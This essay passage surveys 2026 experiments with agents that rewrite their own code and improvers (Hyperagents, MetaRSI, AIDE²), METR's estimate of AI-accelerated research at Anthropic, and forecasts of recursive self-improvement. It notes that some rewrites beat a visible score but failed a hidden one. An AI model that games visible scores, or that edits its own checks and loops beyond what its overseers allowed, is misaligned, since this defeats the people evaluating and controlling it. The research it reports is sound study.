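This design would be expensive to run on a leading model. With five runs per improver, researchers would have to test ten successors and the original. At about $315 per game, the lowest price ARC Prize recorded for GPT-6 Astra, testing all eleven on 55 ARC-AGI-3 games each would cost about $191,000, not counting the improvement runs. Small models and generated games would cost much less, but a gain in the improver measured on a small model might not carry over to a large one.

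## Experiments on agents that rewrite themselves

In 2026, three research groups built loops that rewrite an AI agent. They then ran an old and a new improver from the same starting system, which is the core of a swap test. Two of the groups also tried their agents on kinds of work the loops had not included, so those experiments are relevant to learning speed too.

### What each loop may change

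*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which some of the same researchers had built a year earlier. The older system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent that edits its own harness. The system scores each new version on programming tasks and archives the working ones, and later rounds can branch from any archived version. In 80 rounds, it raised its success rate on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

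The same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. This does not hold outside programming, since an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at changing its own code. The machine also depends on a prompt that it cannot edit. People wrote this prompt, which tells a model to read the agent's code and logs and pick one thing to improve.

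A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that edits both parts, including itself. The meta agent starts with only a language model, a command line, a file editor and an instruction to change any part of the code. It may change prompts, tools, memory and the number of calls to the model, but not the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing which stored version to edit next.

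That rule favours versions with high scores and few descendants. Suppose the three best versions average 60%. A version that also scores 60% but has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that scores 50% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the loop is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker version. The idea is that modifying a mediocre version may lead to improvements that modifying the current best one would not.

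*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop, MetaRSI, that can change more of the system. One component writes training examples from the system's own attempts, one edits the harness and one trains a small addition to the model's weights. A scheduler decides which component runs next and can rewrite each component's instructions. After every complete round, called a term, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions. That agent never changes, and no part of the loop can edit the scoring, the final test tasks or the rule for releasing a new version. The scheduler also may not train the weights on examples from before the latest change to the harness, because an earlier version of the system produced them.

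*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes the third loop, AIDE², from the company Weco. An inner agent does AI research tasks by writing code, running it and trying to raise a score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. Weco calls the loop recursive because each rewrite starts from the last accepted one. But the outer agent, which does the improving, stays the same throughout the main run. It is a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years and use in their product. The main run can therefore show improvement only in the inner agent.

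### Gains in skill

Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns. During the 100 rounds, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible, a task the agent had not practised. A run used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them on rewriting and the rest on testing. The figures below are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

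| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored 0% on paper review because its answers were not in the required format, so that score does not measure how well it could judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right on 49% of them, so any agent that always gave the same answer in the right format would have scored about half. Up to 50 points of the 71-point gain could therefore come from learning to format answers correctly. A better baseline is the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system for automated research, which scored 63% on the same papers.

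The robot test is more convincing because the obvious answer, a reward for height, fails: it makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which engineers had adapted to each task, often stayed with standing. Overall, the difference between the two systems was too small to be statistically significant. Hyperagents matched the adapted system without needing engineers to adapt it.

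Tan and colleagues tested MetaRSI mainly on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that also filled every role in the loop, so no stronger model could supply the improvements. They used two programming benchmarks, 100 hard science questions and 60 problems from a mathematics competition. They gave every method the same allowance of tokens, computing time, proposals and checks, and averaged the results over five runs.

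| Method | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| New training examples only | 2.8 |
| Weights only | 3.9 |
| All three components in a random order | 4.5 |
| Harness only | 6.6 |
| All three in an order that people fixed | 7.3 |
| All three, with MetaRSI's scheduler | 10.9 |

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, the success rate rose from 10.3% to 19.5%. Every method had the same budget, because otherwise a loop with three components could easily beat a loop with one by using more resources. The scheduler beat the fixed order by 3.6 points, about the same as the gain from training the weights alone.

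Weco's main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The inner agent could see one score for its work, but the loop graded it on a second, hidden score. About a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the visible score, so a loop without the hidden score might have kept them.

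Some of the rise in the hidden score may be luck, because the researchers used that score to choose agents in 99 comparisons. They therefore ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the choice.

| Benchmark | Limit per run | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, optimisation contests | $5 | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | $5 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
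| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 100 attempts | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | $15 | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The starting agent was a stripped-down copy of an older Weco agent, so the last column is the harder comparison. On FML-Bench, Weco's agent beat six other research agents, including that older one, and the final agent's lead over Weco's agent is well within the margin of error. The final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is barely larger than the margin, and only its leads on ALE-Bench and the weather task are wide. These results suggest that eight days of automated rewriting produced an agent about as good at machine-learning tasks as the one built through two years of human work, and better at contest optimisation.

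The final agent's code explains part of the gain. The starting agent always built on its best attempt so far and put its full history into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it carries its best solution over to a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench by the end of a run. One accepted change, a rule against picking lucky high scores, never altered a choice when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs.

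### The old improver against the new one

To measure an improver separately from the agent it works on, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A'} \mathrm{score}(A') - \mathrm{score}(A)$$

The improver M stays frozen while it produces k versions of an initial task agent A, and A′ stands for any one of those versions. In practice, the researchers set k to 50, pick the best version on one set of tasks, and report its score on another.

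The researchers then turned to a field in which the loops had not been run, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution and the marking guidelines, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match an expert's. From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to distant descendants. The median imp@50 was 63 percentage points for these hyperagents and 0 for the original hyperagent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained 0.

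That experiment transferred the task agent together with the improver. The transferred task agents initially scored 0% on olympiad grading, but they could still have been easier to improve, for example because they already handled errors in their output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by transferring each part separately. A transferred hyperagent is a chain of code edits, so they could remove every edit to one part and leave the other unchanged.

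| Moved from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both parts | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. One case partly supports the objection, since a transferred task agent gained 56 points with the original improver, but the other four gained far less. The first and third rows amount to a swap test, because each improver had the same starting agent, the same underlying model and 50 rounds.

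The test limits the number of rounds, but within a round an improver can call the model any number of times until a time limit. A later improver that used more compute per round would look better for that reason alone, and Zhang and colleagues mention a comparison at equal compute as future work. The answer format is again a problem. The original agent scored 0% on olympiad grading because the scorer could not read its answers, so an improver that fixed the format got credit for the mathematical ability the model already had. The test therefore mostly measures whether an improver can get a broken agent working.

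Two longer experiments suggest how much remains after that. In the first, hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds of olympiad grading. Those that started from the transferred programs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, which is not a significant difference, so the original improver had made up for the transferred one's head start by the end. In the second, the researchers gave a transferred improver a good human-designed grader, and after 200 rounds it had raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. A gain of four points on a working system is useful, but it is much smaller than 62.

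MetaRSI's comparison has tighter controls and a smaller effect. The original improver ran for one term and produced a new system, and Tan and colleagues made two copies of it. The original improver then worked on one copy, and the improver that the meta layer had since revised worked on the other, with the same budget and final tests. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 points on terminal tasks to 3.3 on competition mathematics. This is one of the few published swap tests that met the full standard in the census by Chen and colleagues.

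The researchers continued both paths for five terms, with a fresh budget each time. The original improver's gain fell from 4.9 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth, and the revised improver's fell from 7.2 to 1.4. Over the five terms, the first path gained 20.7 points and the second 26.2. After the second term the two improvers worked on different systems, so the later gaps, unlike the first, do not isolate the improver's effect.

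The 100% limit on scores explains little of the decline in gains, because the four benchmarks started at an average of 40% and even the better path ended at about 66%. Tan and colleagues instead propose a law that no loop creates capability and every gain comes from outside. On this view, a loop can only rearrange its model's existing abilities by writing them into prompts, examples or weights, and gains shrink as fewer unused abilities remain. They say the law would be wrong if a model could write useful training examples for an ability it had never shown. Gains may also shrink simply because any improver is likely to make the easy repairs first.

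The same pattern appeared in stronger models. Six leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improved their own harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. They gained 7.3 points on average in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

MetaRSI does not show recursive gain by Sunehag's criterion, which requires that each generation can improve on itself by more than the previous one could on the same budget. The first system improved on itself by 10.9 points, but its successor improved by only 7.2, even with the revised improver. The revised improver is still better than the original on any given system, but the difficulty of improving the systems grows faster than the improver's ability.

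Weco ran its own version of the swap test, which it calls an ignition test. Both arms started from the best inner agent after 50 rewrites. In one arm that agent became the improver, and in the other Weco's human-designed agent remained the improver. After three runs of 50 rounds each, the average grades were 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the old one. The new improver seemed to reach that level in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call that a result. Even a tie would be respectable, because the loop had never selected the new improver for its skill at rewriting other agents, although one of the three kinds of task it practised was improving harnesses.

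### Work that the loops had not practised

Olympiad grading was new to the hyperagents but similar to paper review, in which they had also read a long technical text and given one of a few fixed verdicts. An improver that had learned how to build a judge could have used that knowledge directly. Transfer between robots with different bodies, or from a judging task to a game, would be a harder test.

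The transferred code was fairly general, though. The hyperagents had written a tool that records each version's score and a memory file for conclusions. According to one entry, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced at 61%, and the next version should combine the two. According to another, version 66 accepted 94% of the papers and its accuracy fell to 52% because of an overcorrection. Keeping records like these should help an improver in almost any field, much like the general library of pieces in the earlier example of three loops.

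AIDE² was also tested on WeatherBench 2, a task further from its practice, in which an agent must improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program. None of the tasks used in the loop involved weather or physics. The final agent and the version that led after 50 rewrites both found the same family of changes to the program's numerical methods in all three attempts. The starting agent and Weco's own agent found something comparable in at most one attempt out of three. This result is the closest these experiments come to showing faster learning of an unfamiliar task, because the improvement carried over to an unrelated science at the same cost, but it rests on one task and three attempts.

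That task had a $15 limit, and by the end of a run the final agent's prompts were over 40 times smaller than the starting agent's, so each dollar paid for more attempts. Under Sunehag's standard, a better result for the same work is progress. Chollet's formula counts experience and ignores cost, so an agent that succeeds by making more attempts has used more experience and may not have learned faster. FML-Bench limits attempts to 100 instead, which makes it easier to separate faster learning from more attempts. The final agent still beat the starting agent there, by 19.9% to 15.0%. Part of that gap arose because the starting agent's prompts grew too long for the model, which ended five of its 54 runs early. FML-Bench is also close to the work used for practice in the loop.

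The researchers also tested the agents on unseen work, asking them to speed up small programs for graphics chips and then putting the results into real training runs. In 21 of 38 cases, the starting agent's program looked fast in isolation but lost more than half of its speed-up, or crashed, in real use. This happened in 12 cases for the final agent and 15 for Weco's own agent. Neither the loop nor the engineers had targeted these failures. Most of the difference between the final agent and Weco's comes from three cases, so only the improvement over the starting agent is reasonably clear.

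The inventions in both loops also resemble known methods. When Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing stored versions, every run produced a form of the upper confidence bound, a textbook formula that adds a bonus for options a search has tried less often. AIDE² wrote the same formula into its final agent. The hyperagents' versions did better than random choice and slightly worse than the human-designed rule, though neither difference was significant. The formula was almost certainly in the models' training data. In Chollet's terms, the improvers drew heavily on priors, which help more on problems that resemble published research than on those that do not.

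Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured more directly what agents gain from one research task when they move to another. The agents do not rewrite their harnesses or weights, so they can improve only through what they carry over between tasks. Seven models worked on 36 tasks, including speeding up software, training models and writing code for graphics chips. Each task came with a correct but deliberately poor starting program and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. An automatic checker scored the result between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. All seven models used the same harness and attempted every task three times. The study cost about $100,000 in model use.

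Experience from other tasks raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.093 and lowered that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.017. Without that experience, the average scores of the best and worst of the seven models differed by 0.237. Within a single task, past experience usually improved the next attempt, but it could also pass on a wrong conclusion or keep the agent on a mediocre solution. A memory file like the hyperagents' therefore does not guarantee faster learning, and its value depends on whether the model can identify which lessons apply to the new task.

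Li and colleagues also had language models review how new each model's best attempt at each task was, 252 attempts in all. Only three counted as a new approach. Most of the rest adapted or combined known techniques, which agrees with the reinvented formula in the other two loops.

Some loops store their experience in the weights. SOAR, for example, is an ARC system that trains a language model on records of its own searches. Each round of training should make the next search more productive, and that search then supplies better records, so the model is both the solver and part of the improver. But the records all come from grid puzzles, so a higher ARC score could mean either that the model has learned how to search or that it has learned what ARC rules look like. Testing the model on something like the invented card game before and after its ARC training, with a fixed number of hands to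 watch, would distinguish the two explanations. Tan and colleagues describe a related system from 2025, Self-Adapting Language Models, in which the model writes edits that become its own training data. The same test would apply to it.

Tan and colleagues ran MetaRSI's final tests on held-out problems from the four benchmarks on which it had improved, not on a new kind of task, so the results show only that its better improver is better at raising those scores. In their survey of 45 recent self-improving systems, 69% used a test suite, an answer key or another free automated check to choose changes. A loop can practise wherever such a check exists, which favours familiar programming and mathematics over the unfamiliar tasks that Chollet's standard requires.

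| System | More skill | Better improver | Faster learning of unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in programming | No gain when its hand-adapted version moved to olympiad grading | No sign of it outside programming |
| Hyperagents | Yes, though part of the rise came from fixing the answer format | Yes from a broken starting agent, with equal rounds but not equal computing | Partly: the improver got a new kind of agent working sooner, but the task resembled earlier practice |
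| MetaRSI | Yes, on four benchmarks with equal budgets | Yes, by 2.3 points, with gains that shrink every term | Untested |
| AIDE² | Yes, and at least level with an agent that people designed | Inconclusive after three runs per improver | Some evidence from one weather task at a fixed cost |
| Agents in *Beyond Final Scores* | Depends on the model: up 0.093 for one, down 0.017 for another | Does not apply, because no improver changes | Mixed, since experience from other tasks can help or mislead |

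## Whether AI laboratories' faster progress meets the standard

Hyperagents and MetaRSI can edit a harness or train a small addition to a model. An AI laboratory runs a similar loop on the whole model: its current models help staff build the next one, which then helps them build its successor. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes this loop at OpenAI. The company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The agents write code and run experiments, while people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

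Each round of AI development uses models, staff, computers and data, and whether the loop counts as self-improvement depends on which of these belong to the "self". If only the models do, the staff are outside help, as Lenat was when he removed poor rules from Eurisko each morning. If the whole company does, every gain counts, including those from hiring people or buying chips, so even a company without any AI could qualify by reinvesting its profits.

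To test whether AI improves AI, a laboratory could measure what the models add while the staff, computers and data stay the same. Two groups of equally skilled researchers would try to improve copies of the same older model, with the same chips and data. One group would use last year's model as its assistant, and the other would use this year's. The test would occupy expensive researchers and computers for months.

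### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

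Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

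When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone could instead reflect a steady pace with one jump when Claude Mythos appeared.

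METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra pace, a rate of 1.9 is made up of 1 for the old pace, about 0.7 from AI and about 0.2 from everything else. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Some of Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" there, but for now the company still depends on its staff to improve its models.

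Outsiders cannot check the claim that AI caused the faster progress. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the material to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

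METR's estimate still carries more weight than the company's own statements. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

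Even an undisputed doubling in the rate of progress would not prove that a self-improvement loop caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. At about that time, reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new training method can therefore produce a jump nearly as large as the one METR measured, whether people or AI invented the method.

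### What the index and the time horizon measure

The AECI measures how well each model does on a set of benchmarks. The two hypothetical laboratories described at the start would raise it equally, although one trained its system on practice puzzles and the other changed how its system learns. The index therefore tracks skill over time and does not account for the examples or work a model needs for an unfamiliar task.

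*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a claim about the speed of progress needs a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale. If three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40 on a test, the second year's gain is twice the first year's, so progress has doubled in speed. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains are equal and progress has not accelerated. METR's "twice as fast" claim depends on a similar choice of scale.

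METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long skilled people take to do a task. METR records these times and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from them. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures a task's difficulty, and that the model itself may finish in far less time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

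On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is fairly secure, since ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

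A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean faster learning. METR reports that agents usually finish faster than people, partly because they look up less and can often write the code in one attempt, so much of their advantage comes from what they already know. Chollet's formula would treat that knowledge as part of a model's priors and discount it, whereas the time horizon counts it in full. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning from one model generation to the next because it counts moves on new games, but it also does not adjust for what a model learned in training.

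Laboratories have also published much shorter horizons for their own daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with a forecast that converts ECI scores into METR horizons. For 1 September, the forecast gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecast implied.

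The forecast is probably too high to be a fair substitute for METR's measurements, because a model's horizon at 80% success is shorter than its horizon at 50%, and the best public models had reached only 27 hours at 50% by November. Naam also considers the objection that some requests inside a company are impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it could do only on very short tasks.

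Some of the gap may still come from the model's unfamiliarity with the work. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a newcomer can start at once, while real work usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and existing code, which a model has to learn on the job. OpenAI's claim about tasks that take a researcher several days does not contradict the 12-minute figure, since a system can finish some long tasks and still fail one in five of the short ones.

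### How progress can speed up while each improvement costs more

Progress can also speed up while research becomes less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept adding researchers.

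AI can hide the same decline in a laboratory. For example, a team of ten researchers might make improvements of equal size, each needing twice as much work as the last, while AI multiplies each researcher's output first by 1, then by 4, then by 16.

| Improvement | Total work, in unaided researcher-months | Multiplier from AI help | Calendar months | Staff time, in researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
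| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 2.5 | 25 |

The third improvement takes a quarter of the time and staff hours of the first, but four times as much work. The laboratory would fail Sunehag's test of recursive gain, which requires a comparable improvement for less work, unless only staff hours counted as work. The faster pace also depends on ever more AI help. If the multiplier stayed at 16, the fourth improvement would take 5 months and the fifth would take 10, as long as the first.

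Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much faster algorithmic progress would have to be to explain Anthropic's doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute grew no faster than before, algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed to double the total, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times.

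Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Progress 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

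If Cotra is right, ten times the effective labour produces twice the progress, so each unit of progress takes about five times as much labour as before. Part of the increase comes from harder ideas and part from the shortage of computers for experiments. The models have made Anthropic's staff far more productive, but the estimate is no evidence that improvements now take less total work.

Tasks other than coding could limit the gain further. In a discussion of a model of researcher productivity by Thomas Kwa of METR, a commenter considers researchers who spend half their time on work that AI cannot speed up. If that work is a strict bottleneck, they can at most double their useful code, even if writing code takes no time.

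### A feedback loop or a single jump

Mowshowitz interprets METR's result as a real feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Based on a simple extrapolation, Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

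The disagreement is mostly about whether the acceleration will compound. AI could double the pace of research once and leave it there, so that each year brings as much progress as two used to. In a compounding loop, the doubling would itself speed up research further. One year of data cannot distinguish these cases. Burtsev's condition, that each advance must help later research more than it uses up easy ideas, applies here, but the material Anthropic removed includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts that could help test it.

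Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

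Naam thinks the forecasts give too much weight to benchmarks, and his figures from OpenAI and Google support a slower forecast for those two companies. The figures are weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data and may be ahead. Estimates of what comes next differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

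### Work that no program can check

Most of the measured acceleration comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that work that is harder to check might not have sped up as much. Companies cannot easily use reinforcement learning when nobody knows for months whether an answer was good.

METR's November update included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, he, Rishi Bommasani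 and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

METR's open-ended tasks were probably less familiar to the models than a standard benchmark, but they were also less precisely stated and harder to grade, so poor results cannot be attributed to slow learning alone. The failure to design a useful evaluation matters most for a self-improving loop, because the loop uses its tests to decide which changes to keep.

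The best evidence that this progress meets the standard comes from the year's mathematics. Faisal's report on the ARC Prize results names two open problems that AI helped to solve, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. Models could not have copied those proofs from their training data, and finding them takes new combinations of ideas over a long chain of reasoning, which is hard to describe as practice on familiar tasks.

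But a finished proof does not show how efficiently a model learned. A proof checker such as Lean can test every step, so a model can fail thousands of times and learn from each failure, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Those attempts would count towards Chollet's measure of experience to the extent that they gave the model new information, but the finished proof does not record them. These problems also come with an exact statement that someone else has written.

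Some AI research can be checked in a similar way, for example by testing whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computation. The proofs are a good reason to expect rapid gains in that kind of work. It is harder to check whether the score is worth pursuing, or which direction to try once it stops rising, and OpenAI still leaves those decisions to its staff.
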